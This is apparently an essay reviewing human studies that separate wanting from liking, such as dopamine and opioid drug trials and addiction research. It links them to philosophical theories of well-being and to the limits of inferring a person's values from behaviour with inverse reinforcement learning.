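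L-DOPA can increase how much pleasure people expect. Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, asked 61 volunteers how happy they would be to go on holiday in each of 80 places. The volunteers then took a placebo and imagined being in half of the places. Before imagining the other half, 29 took L-DOPA and 32 took a second placebo. When they rated the places again the next day, the L-DOPA group expected more happiness from those they had imagined on the drug. The second placebo had no such effect.

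The volunteers also chose between pairs of places that they had originally rated equally. Those whose expectations L-DOPA had raised most were the most likely to pick the places they had imagined while on the drug. But the drug had not made the volunteers any happier while they were imagining. Sharot and colleagues could not tell whether it had increased predicted pleasure directly or had first made the places more attractive. Either way, dopamine can affect how much people say they would enjoy something, even if it adds nothing to their enjoyment.

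A minority of patients with Parkinson's disease who take dopamine drugs for years develop new compulsions. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, cite studies of patients who began to gamble, shop, pursue sex or take their medication compulsively, often without saying that they liked these things any more than before. Liggins and colleagues add that L-DOPA releases the most dopamine in patients with these compulsions. In these patients, a larger release is associated with wanting the drug more, but not with liking it more.

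These compulsions probably show "wanting" growing without felt liking, but the drugs are not the only cause. Most patients never become compulsive, and a large dopamine response is also more common in those who seek novelty and fun. Some evidence about mood conflicts with this interpretation. *Behavioral Effects of Stimulated Dopamine Release and D2-like Receptor Displacement* (2025) found that amphetamine improved mood in Parkinson's patients, and attributed the improvement to dopamine in the ventral striatum and nearby regions. This could be a direct effect on pleasure or an indirect one, since Liggins and colleagues note that people may feel better because they are pursuing their goals more actively.

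In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient, known as B-19, who could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath thought the stimulation was intensely pleasurable, but Berridge has since argued that it may mostly have made the patient want to press again. The case shows that brain stimulation can drive a person to repeat an action, but Heath had no separate measures of wanting and liking, so we can't tell whether pleasure was the reason. A single psychiatric patient is also a poor basis for a general claim.

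### Working for a dose that feels like nothing

In a study that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button delivered a very low dose of cocaine and the other only salt water. The dose was too weak to cause any pleasure, arousal or detectable change in heart function, and the users said that both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, though they often insisted that they had been trying the two equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but would not work for a real placebo.

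The users' choices revealed a preference that they sincerely denied having. Robinson and Berridge see this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. The lack of conscious desire is hard to dispute. The lack of pleasure is less certain because "liking" can also be unconscious, so a faint hedonic reaction might have kept the users pressing even though they felt no pleasure. The studies therefore show pursuit without felt liking, but they don't establish that "liking" was absent.

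Unconscious influences can also affect people without addictions. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces, flashed too briefly for them to notice. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it than after neutral faces, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, and the faces had no effect on people who were not thirsty. Psychologists have struggled to reproduce many effects of this type, so the cocaine and morphine results are firmer evidence.

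### Blocking dopamine or opioids in healthy people

Two trials tested the rat findings more directly by giving healthy people one of two drugs or a placebo. Both used 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors, and 50 mg of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. The rat experiments suggest that amisulpride should reduce only wanting and naltrexone should reduce both wanting and liking.

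*Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (Soutschek, Weber and colleagues, 2021) found neither pattern. The researchers showed volunteers 40 everyday items, such as candles and batteries, and asked how much they wanted and liked each one. Halfway through, the volunteers played a game that decided which items they would take home. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

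| Drug | People | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 39 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Naltrexone (opioid blocker) | 37 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Amisulpride (dopamine blocker) | 40 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Only the drop in wanting under naltrexone, the opioid blocker, was statistically significant. Naltrexone had no clear effect on liking, and the dopamine blocker had no clear effect on either rating. The volunteers gave these ratings in a brain scanner, which showed that naltrexone also strengthened the link between the striatum and a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control. The researchers could not show that this change caused the lower ratings.

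Soutschek and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about their result. Volunteers could not use or consume the items before rating them, so the liking ratings may have been too insensitive to register an effect of naltrexone. The naltrexone dose blocks about 95 per cent of its main target receptors, while the amisulpride dose blocks about 85 per cent. The researchers also had no ratings from before the volunteers took the drugs, so the groups may have differed from the start.

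Korb and colleagues' most interesting reply draws on a task the same volunteers did later that day. It measured how strongly cues for a reward drove their actions, much like the experiment in which rats pressed a lever during a sound that predicted sugar. Amisulpride did affect this task, which they describe as a disruption of motivation. The drug may therefore have weakened the effect of cues on people's actions without changing how much they said they wanted the rewards. Timing could also explain the difference, because the volunteers began the ratings only an hour after taking the pill and did the cue task later.

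Korb and colleagues measured ratings and behaviour in the same task. Their 131 volunteers received sweet milk with varying amounts of chocolate, or gentle strokes on the forearm. In each round they rated how much they wanted the reward on offer, then squeezed a handgrip. The harder they squeezed, the better their chance of getting it. After receiving a reward, they rated how much they liked it. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, which served as a human version of the taste reactivity test.

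Both drugs made people squeeze less hard, though the groups did not differ in maximum grip strength. Only naltrexone reduced their positive facial reactions as they received the rewards they liked. Both results match the predictions from rats, and the effects were clearest for the milk. This is the best controlled evidence that lowering dopamine can reduce how hard a person works for a reward without reducing the hedonic reaction to it. Its weakness is that it relies on facial reactions, and adults can smile or suppress a smile for many reasons. Soutschek and colleagues avoided facial measures because they are open to other interpretations.

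Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking, so a team that collected only ratings would have missed both effects. Soutschek and colleagues found that the same dose of naltrexone reduced wanting, and the lack of a drop here casts some doubt on that finding. However, the two trials used very different rewards, and a small effect could easily appear in one and not the other.

### Pleasure from music

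The strongest evidence that dopamine affects felt liking in people comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) tested 27 people in three sessions each. Before listening to music, participants took levodopa (L-DOPA), the dopamine blocker risperidone, or a placebo. They rated their pleasure while the music played and could bid their own money for songs. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced both.

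Side effects such as drowsiness or nausea are unlikely to explain these opposite effects, because they would not make music more enjoyable on one of the drugs. Risperidone also blocks some serotonin receptors, but levodopa does not. A better objection is that pleasure and anticipation are hard to separate in music. Someone who rates a song as it plays may be reporting how eagerly she awaits the chorus, and Sharot and colleagues found that dopamine can raise expected pleasure. In PsyPost's *listening to the music you love*, Ferreri warned against concluding that taking dopamine would increase anyone's enjoyment of music.

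The team then ran a similar experiment with opioid drugs, which should have changed musical pleasure if people's enjoyment depends on the same chemistry as a rat's enjoyment of sugar. In Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues (2022), *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure*, 21 people listened to music after taking a placebo, naltrexone, or oxycodone, which activates opioid receptors. Half of the excerpts were their own favourites. The drugs did not change how much pleasure people reported or how often they felt chills, but people sweated more at moments of high pleasure on oxycodone than on naltrexone. Sweating is a sign of arousal, but it does not by itself show that the arousal was pleasant.

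Earlier studies of opioids and music produced conflicting results. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (Mallik and colleagues, 2017), naltrexone dulled both positive and negative emotions. Mas-Herrero and colleagues point out that it also did so for unpleasant music, and they describe a larger study of 49 people in which naltrexone did not change reported pleasure.

Dopamine drugs changed how much pleasure people reported from music, while opioid drugs mostly did not. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with sugar in rats, and it counts against a clean division in which dopamine controls wanting and opioids control liking. Other human studies suggest that opioids affect wanting too. In one cited by Korb and colleagues, a drug that activates opioid receptors made people like attractive faces more and work harder to look at them. The rat evidence didn't support a clean division either,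 since opioids at the "liking" sites also made the rats eat more.

### What a rating of wanting or liking records

In 2016 Eva Pool and colleagues published a systematic review of how human studies had measured wanting and liking. Most studies used methods consistent with the animal research, but many measured wanting much as others measured liking. They suspected that both kinds of measure often picked up expected pleasantness, which is neither "wanting" nor "liking". This could make the two look inseparable in people even if they are separate in the brain.

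Suppose a researcher shows someone a picture of a candle and asks her to rate how much she wants it. She probably thinks about whether she would use it and how nice it would be to have, then reports a considered desire. Incentive salience may have briefly drawn her to the candle when the picture appeared, but it can act without her noticing and may have faded by the time she gives her rating. If amisulpride reduces only that brief attraction, her rating will stay the same.

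Questions about liking often require people to predict or remember how something feels. In *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) review the questionnaires that clinicians use to diagnose a loss of pleasure. In one, patients imagine watching a sunset in an untouched part of the world. In another, they describe themselves as they have been for most of their adult lives. In economists' terms, the first measures predicted utility and the second remembered utility. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues suggest that some people with depression may still have normal "liking" reactions but value those reactions less when remembering or anticipating them. A questionnaire would record these patients as unable to feel pleasure.

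Asking people about their pleasure while they feel it avoids this problem, and Ferreri's team did so. Korb's team asked just after each reward, which still relies on memory, but only over a short gap. However, Berridge cites evidence that paying close attention to a pleasant feeling can weaken it, so asking people about their pleasure may change what they report.

Measuring behaviour does not fully solve the problem. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* (2023) points out that if researchers measure "wanting" by how hard people work for something, they cannot then use it to explain why people work hard for it. Effort also reflects considered desire. A man may squeeze a handgrip because the sight of chocolate milk draws him, because he has calmly decided that he would like some, or both. In Korb's trial, the lower effort under amisulpride probably reflected weaker incentive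 salience. We can infer this only because the researchers also recorded the volunteers' stated wants, which did not fall with effort.

Psychologists have also tried computer tasks that infer people's attitudes from how fast they sort words or pictures. In *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019) report that scores on the best-known of these, the Implicit Association Test, predict behaviour poorly. They suggest one reason is that the test measures how people evaluate a thing, while behaviour may depend more on whether they want it. They recommend newer tasks designed to measure wanting without asking people about it.

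The same difficulty arises when a company asks users what they want from its service. If their answers don't match their swipes, neither is necessarily a mistake.

### The dispute over opioid addiction

The evidence for incentive-sensitisation theory came mainly from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine, and critics have argued that the theory does not apply to heroin and other opioids. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) set out these objections at length and argue that the theory does apply to opioids.

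The most serious objection comes from brain scans. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain displaces some of the tracer, so a drop in the tracer's signal indicates a release. In one study, 50 mg of heroin gave addicted people a euphoric high with no detectable release of dopamine. A second study by the same research group found no release when addicted people received an opioid or when they merely expected heroin. David Nutt and colleagues concluded that dopamine has a less important role, if any, in opioid addiction.

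Robinson and Berridge respond that the people in both studies had used heroin for about ten years, were on methadone treatment, and had taken their last dose only 24 hours earlier. In animals, tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitisation at that stage, and sensitisation often appears only after days or weeks without the drug. Two studies of people who were not dependent on opioids did find dopamine release. In one of them, morphine reduced the tracer signal by 8 to 9 per cent. Critics called this very small, but Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that a 10 per cent reduction can require a fivefold rise in dopamine. Another study, of the painkiller alfentanil, found a change in the opposite direction. Robinson and Berridge accept that the human scans are few and somewhat contradictory.

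Another objection is that both people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places, which suggests that the two drugs are rewarding for different reasons. Robinson and Berridge accept the finding but argue that it concerns where people choose to take drugs, while their theory concerns why some users later feel compelled to take them. They also cite many studies in which cues for opioids set off craving, and one in which stronger craving was associated with more activity in the nucleus accumbens. The theory predicts this, but the scans did not measure dopamine, and other theories of addiction also allow for craving.

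The theory may well apply to some opioid addiction, but there is still little direct evidence that human opioid users have a sensitised dopamine system. If heroin can make people euphoric without a detectable release of dopamine, as the disputed scans suggest, then intense pleasure probably does not depend on such a release. In the morphine study, too, people with a larger dopamine response reported less of a high.

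### How often the two separate

Human studies leave little doubt that how much people want something can differ from how much they like it. Volunteers on a dopamine blocker worked less for milk, though they enjoyed it as much as anyone else. Some Parkinson's patients gambled more without enjoying it more, and cocaine users sought a dose they could not feel. But drugs or disease had altered the brain in all these cases, and none of the studies followed healthy people in daily life.

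The limited evidence from healthy people is mixed. When Soutschek and colleagues compared ratings of everyday items, wanting and liking correlated at 0.71, so people mostly wanted the things they liked. Ihssen and Wadsley found a correlation of only 0.22 between urges to use social media and enjoyment of it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from ratings of particular objects and the second from answers to general questions about a habit. But they are consistent with the idea that the gap between wanting and liking depends on the reward, and may be wider for social media feeds, which are full of cues, than for everyday items.

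Severe separation between wanting and liking is probably uncommon, even among people exposed to addictive drugs. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that fewer than 4 per cent of patients who receive opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. Milder cases could be far more common, but nobody can count them from people's choices alone.

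## Three thought experiments about what is good for a person

Neuroscience can show that someone "wants" a thing without liking it, but not which of these states makes her life go better. That is a question about well-being, meaning what is good for a person in itself and not just for what it leads to. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts the answers into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils her desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Another possible answer, which draws on work about free will, is that a want counts only if the person endorses it.

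Philosophers test these views with imaginary cases that separate states which usually occur together, much as Berridge's laboratory used drugs and lasers to do this in rats.

### Parfit's addictive drug

On the simplest desire theory, as Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what you want is good for you in itself, and the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. The theory is appealing because it seems odd to tell someone that a thing is good for her if nothing about it could ever attract her.

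Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You always can, because Parfit gives you ample supplies. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and you spend the rest of your days as you did before. You would prefer not to be an addict, and you always regret becoming one. The regret is mild, since the main inconvenience is having to remember to carry the drug.

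A theory that adds up desires implies that Parfit has made you better off. It assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3, and both are counted afresh each day. With the drug, each day scores 10 − 3 = 7. Without it, there is no morning desire and your wish not to be an addict is fulfilled, so each day scores 3. On this theory, the drug leaves you 4 points better off every day, or 14,600 over ten years. Parfit finds this implausible, because you get nothing from the injections except the end of a desire that he gave you. A company would be making the same calculation if it created an urge in its users and then counted every visit as a benefit to them.

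Desire theorists could try ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, because the sensation would not be painful if she did not dislike it. The revised theory would ignore her desire, and so would imply that great pain is not bad for her.

His own solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the first injection, you would prefer a life without the drug. The morning desires do not count separately because you already took them into account when you formed that preference.

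However, global preferences can depend on what a person has already chosen. Parfit imagines that he would be glad of his evening whether he went to a party or stayed at home to read *King Lear*. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. A record of his choices would contain only one of the evenings, so nobody could make that comparison from it.

### Attraction and mere disposition

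Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, objects that theories based on global preferences are wrong about self-sacrifice. Suppose you turn a runaway trolley away from five strangers and onto yourself. You preferred this outcome, so such a theory seems to imply that dying was in your interest. Adding up desires avoids that conclusion, because death deprives you of everything you would later have wanted and got. But this approach brings back the problem of the drug.

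Heathwood responds by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it. In the other sense, which he calls genuine attraction, people want a thing when it appeals to them and they feel some enthusiasm for it. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to walk in the country, but a depressed acquaintance asks for his company, and he visits with a sinking heart. He wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk attracted him. Heathwood argues that only wants in the sense of genuine attraction affect well-being.

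So if Parfit's addict takes the drug each morning without enthusiasm, taking it does him no good. He resembles a man Warren Quinn imagined, who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off but has no interest in doing so.

Parfit does not specify whether the drug appeals to the addict. If it does, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits the addict, even if he wishes he did not have it. Heathwood argues that a drug with no side effects, no rising doses and no interference with work or relationships is more like a new food or hobby than a real addiction. This is consistent, but the comparison leaves out the regret, since few people wish they had never found a hobby they love. Heathwood could count the regret as a genuine aversion, but Parfit made it too weak to outweigh the morning desires. Anyone who thinks the regret should count for more than its strength warrants needs a different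 theory.

Economists and decision theorists tend to use the behavioural sense of desire, partly because choices reveal such desires, which makes welfare measurable. Heathwood replies that a theory isn't true just because it makes welfare easy to measure. Choices can also exaggerate how much a desire matters to someone's well-being. In an example he takes from Fred Feldman, a woman at a museum overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and thinks that she wouldn't want that either. She would pay more to avoid it than for almost anything else she wants that day. Judged by what she would pay, her new desire is very strong, but fulfilling it doesn't make her any better off.

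### Where incentive salience belongs

Incentive salience can look like wanting in the merely behavioural sense. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless showed no enthusiasm for what it delivered. On Heathwood's theory, satisfying that kind of want did not benefit them.

Heathwood describes a smoker who craves cigarettes almost constantly during the month in which he quits, yet wants even more not to smoke, because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. Heathwood treats the craving as genuine attraction and the wish not to smoke as merely behavioural, since not smoking has no real appeal for him. This explains why the month was hard, even though quitting was good for him in the long run. It also means that the craving, the state most like incentive salience, counts directly towards his well-being, while his considered desire not to smoke counts only through its later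 effects.

Heathwood's view of pleasure may help with cravings that end in disappointment. He thinks that if something genuinely attracts a person and she believes she has it, she thereby takes pleasure in it. If so, an addicted person who craves a drug but gets no pleasure from it is no longer genuinely attracted to it once she has taken it, so it is doubtful that she benefits. He does not rest his theory on this view.

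So incentive salience is behavioural when people cannot feel it. When they feel it as a craving, it probably counts as attraction, at least until they get what they crave. Peter Railton has suggested that a desire combines attraction with striving. That fits Korb's trial, in which a dopamine blocker reduced people's effort but not their stated wants.

### Nozick's experience machine

Parfit's drug is not a problem for hedonists, who can say that the injections have no value because they bring no pleasure. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a case that is much harder for them. Scientists can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain while you float in a tank, convinced that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out briefly to choose your next experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs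 you to stay outside. If only felt experience matters, you should plug in for life, but Nozick thinks we would refuse.

Nozick argues that we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made. Nozick then imagines a machine that turns you into any sort of person you want to be, and another that produces in the world any result you would have produced. He is most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. In 1989 he added that we also want our choices to be real.

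In 1989 Nozick argued that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. That is closer to an objective list theory than to a desire theory. He rejected the reading on which the thought experiment supports desire theories because people in the tank do not get the real friendships and achievements they want. He also allowed that the machine's pleasures could be acceptable in limited doses, so his argument does not count against occasional entertainment.

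A hedonist might answer that refusing the machine shows what people want, not what is good for them. But Nozick asked whether life in the machine would be the best life, and someone who refuses may well think it would be worse for her, not just dislike the idea.

Others doubt that the refusals show how much people value reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, argues that people may refuse because of risk aversion or status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. He tested the idea in 2010 by reversing the case. Students imagined learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version, they would leave for a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose reality. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students, and 66 chose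 reality.

The prison version is weak evidence of bias, because anyone has good reason to avoid prison. A neutral version, which emphasised the life that students already had, is more informative, and 59 per cent of those who read it preferred to stay in the machine. Basil Smith gave a similar version to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay. But Smith also criticised De Brigard's small samples and argued that the reversed cases differ from Nozick's in how they treat people's relationships. Some respondents may have chosen to stay because they wanted to keep their friends and families, not because they preferred whatever was familiar.

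Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking students whether a stranger called Boris should connect to a machine. In an early experiment, 45 of 93 students (48 per cent) thought he should. In another version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither option was more familiar, and 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) thought he should connect. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. Weijers later concluded, more cautiously, that once the case is relatively free of bias, it gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

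The experiments show that the original refusals are unreliable, but about 40 per cent of the students still did not think Boris should connect, even though his life in the machine would be far more enjoyable. Some philosophers also argue that trained philosophers' judgements about such cases deserve more weight than other people's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection.

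Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit points out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving a problem do not share one distinctive feeling. On a view he calls preference-hedonism, one experience is better than another if the person prefers it, knowing what both are like. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Preference-hedonism implies that the torment was better for him, although the euphoria would have scored higher on a rating of how pleasant he felt.

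### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will begins with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own first-order desires to do things. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take it. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is wanting a desire to lead one to act. The doctor has no such volition in favour of his craving.

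Frankfurt then compares three people with the same irresistible addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always struggles against it, but always loses. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. By taking that side, he identifies with that desire and makes it more truly his own, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires should win. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons too. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

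Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although his will is not free. Scanlon explains that the addict acts on a desire he wants to act on, but only by coincidence, since the addiction would have made him take the drug anyway.

All three addicts would leave the same record of drug-taking, but the unwilling addict fights the craving, the willing one would protect it and the wanton does neither. So behaviour can be evidence of endorsement if it includes people's attempts to change their own desires, such as blocking an app on their phones. This evidence is imperfect, since someone might also block an app in a passing mood.

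In 1975 Gary Watson questioned why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton does not care whether he takes the drug. If she needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, she may need a fourth to support the third, and so on without end.

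Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a decisive commitment ends it, because the person has decided that there is nothing further to ask. Watson called that arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". In later work Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no active wish to change things. Peeters thinks Frankfurt's later attempts solve the regress but still don't explain what makes someone a person. Satisfaction is also a doubtful sign of endorsement, because people can stop wanting change out of resignation or habit.

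Watson thought that values come first, since people usually ask which action is most worth doing rather than which of their desires they would like to win. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. Watson took people's values to be the principles and aims they would state when calm and not deceiving themselves. He recognised that values can be hard to identify. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still feel guilty about the idea long after she stops seeing any reason to stay married. She might report that guilt if a survey asked about her values.

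Frankfurt was writing about freedom, so using endorsement to measure well-being takes a further argument. Some philosophers have proposed counting only second-order desires, but rats and babies have none, and their lives can clearly go well or badly. Parfit's objection about pain is easier to answer. A woman in pain would prefer not to have the desire for relief, but while the pain lasts she wants that desire to move her, so she endorses acting on it.

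### What a learner would have to track

The evidence a system would need to learn what is good for the woman still scrolling at half past twelve depends on which theory is true.

| Theory | What the learner would track | What the fortieth clip does for her |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of desires | Every desire and its strength | A gain if the urge to watch is stronger than the wish to sleep |
| Global preferences | Her preference about the habit as a whole | A loss, because she wishes she could drop the habit |
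| Genuine attraction | Desires for things that appeal to her | A gain only if the clip appeals to her, less whatever attractive things tiredness costs her later |
| Hedonism | Felt liking, moment by moment | Almost no gain, and a loss if she feels worse tomorrow |
| Endorsement | Wants she approves of after reflection | A loss, because she stands by her wish to sleep |

Clicks come closest to measuring the first row, though they do not show whether the desire she acted on outweighs all the others over time. Asking her about the habit would help measure global preferences and endorsement, if she answers candidly. A hedonist would need frequent reports of how she feels and a way to combine them. Nozick points out that most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness with the same total, so adding up the reports might not be enough.

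On an objective list theory, all these signals are at best indirect evidence of what is good for a person, because sleep or knowledge could be good for her even if she neither wanted nor enjoyed it. Ideal-adviser theories and coherent extrapolated volition appeal to what people would want if they were better informed, so an AI following them would have to predict wants that she may not yet have.

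### What a person is entitled to decide

Knowing what is good for someone does not settle who should decide. Heathwood imagines that you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so that your friend can have it. If the thought of your friend eating it doesn't appeal to you, you have chosen what is worse for yourself, but nobody had the right to force the slice on you for your own good.

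The same applies to larger choices. A hedonist may believe that almost everyone would be better off in Nozick's tank and still think it wrong to put anyone there against their will. Parfit discusses a man, first imagined by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass although he could make great progress in applied mathematics. Someone could think the man is wasting his life and still think he has the right to do so.

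The unwilling addict makes it harder to say whether others are entitled to intervene, because he acts on a desire he does not want to act on. Someone who takes the drug away might be interfering with his choice or helping him carry out a decision he has already made. If he asked for this help in advance, the case for giving it is strong. If he did not, his regret is evidence that he might welcome it, but it is not permission. The same is true of the woman with the video app, who regrets her habit but has not asked anyone to lock her phone at eleven.

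## Inferring a drug user's values from behaviour

The unwilling addict could tell a friend that he hates his craving, but a system that only records what he does has to infer his values from his behaviour. The standard method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function and the system learns to maximise it. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. But Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often unclear what reward function to write for a task like scrambling an egg. The inverse method starts with someone who already does the task and looks for a reward function that would explain their behaviour.

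Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the method both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward function to act on. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but this is not enough to pick out one reward function. For example, if every action earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal. They therefore chose the function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

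Real people are less consistent than this, so later researchers assumed that choices are noisy. In the usual model, the probability of choosing an action a is proportional to exp(βR(a)):

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / (the sum of exp(βR(b)) over every available action b)

R(a) is the reward of action a, and β sets how closely choices follow rewards. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost always takes the option with the highest reward. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If an action has later consequences, engineers replace R(a) with the total reward the person can expect from then on.

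Economists arrived at the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, partly for reasons an observer cannot see. Some machine-learning methods instead treat the randomness as error. Neither assumption suits addiction well, because an addicted person's lapses follow a pattern. According to *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), researchers often treat reversed choices as noise without examining them in detail.

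### An invented record

In an invented example, a man has several chances a day to take a drug, which is equally easy to get each time. Half the time he encounters a cue, such as the friend he used to take it with. He takes the drug on 90 per cent of the occasions with a cue and 20 per cent of those without one.

With two options, we can rearrange the formula to get the reward difference from the choices:

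R(use) − R(abstain) = (1/β) × ln(P(use)/P(abstain))

Let β be 1. When the cue is present, the difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. When it is absent, the difference is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. If the engineers pool all the occasions, he takes the drug 55 per cent of the time, and the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. So the same man appears to value the drug highly, to prefer abstaining, or to be nearly indifferent, depending on which occasions the engineers use.

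The sizes of these numbers depend on β, which cannot be inferred from the choices alone. Setting β to 2 would halve all three. The pooled figure also depends on where the man spends his time. If he moved to another town and met the cue on only one occasion in five, he would take the drug 34 per cent of the time. The pooled difference would then be about −0.7, although he would react to the cue as before.

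Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002) cites research in which American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less than other young male addicts. A plausible explanation is that the soldiers met fewer triggers at home, though they may also have differed from those addicts in other ways.

None of the three numbers measures liking. If the man now gets half as much pleasure from the drug as he did five years ago but still takes it equally often, the formula gives the same results. The 2.2 does not show that he enjoys the drug more when his friend is there. He may also love it at other times, despite the −1.4, but abstain because he has to work.

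The numbers do not measure endorsement either. They would be the same whether he had been trying to quit for years or was Frankfurt's willing addict. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely assuming that behaviour reveals values, without considering alternatives.

### Several explanations for the same choices

One explanation of the record is that the man is rational and the cue changes how rewarding the drug is. He gains 2.2 from taking it with his friend and loses 1.4 from taking it alone, so he mostly takes it when they are together and avoids it when he is alone. Another explanation is that the drug is always worth −1.4 to him, but the cue adds a push of 3.6 unrelated to his values, which again gives a total of 2.2. The push works much like a raised κ in the model of the salt lever.

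The push could also act in the other direction. Perhaps the drug is always worth 2.2 to him, and shame holds him back when he is alone. All three explanations predict 90 per cent and 20 per cent exactly, but an assistant trying to help him would act differently depending on which one is true.

| Explanation | Value of the drug compared with abstaining | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| The cue changes the reward | 2.2 with the cue, −1.4 without it | Getting the drug when his friend is there |
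| The cue pushes him to use | Always −1.4 | Avoiding the cue, or resisting it |
| Shame stops him when alone | Always 2.2 | Feeling less ashamed |

Most people who know about addiction would favour the second explanation. But suppose a woman takes an ordinary painkiller on 90 per cent of the days when she has a migraine and 20 per cent of other days. Her record is the same as the man's, with the migraine in place of the friend. Almost everyone would say that the painkiller is worth more to her when her head hurts, and nobody would say that the migraine distorts her true values.

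The numbers are identical, so our different judgments come from what we believe about pain and addiction. The economics paper *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Someone's earlier preferences seem the right standard for judging her welfare if temptation has changed them, but her later ones seem right if the change came from illness or parenthood.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

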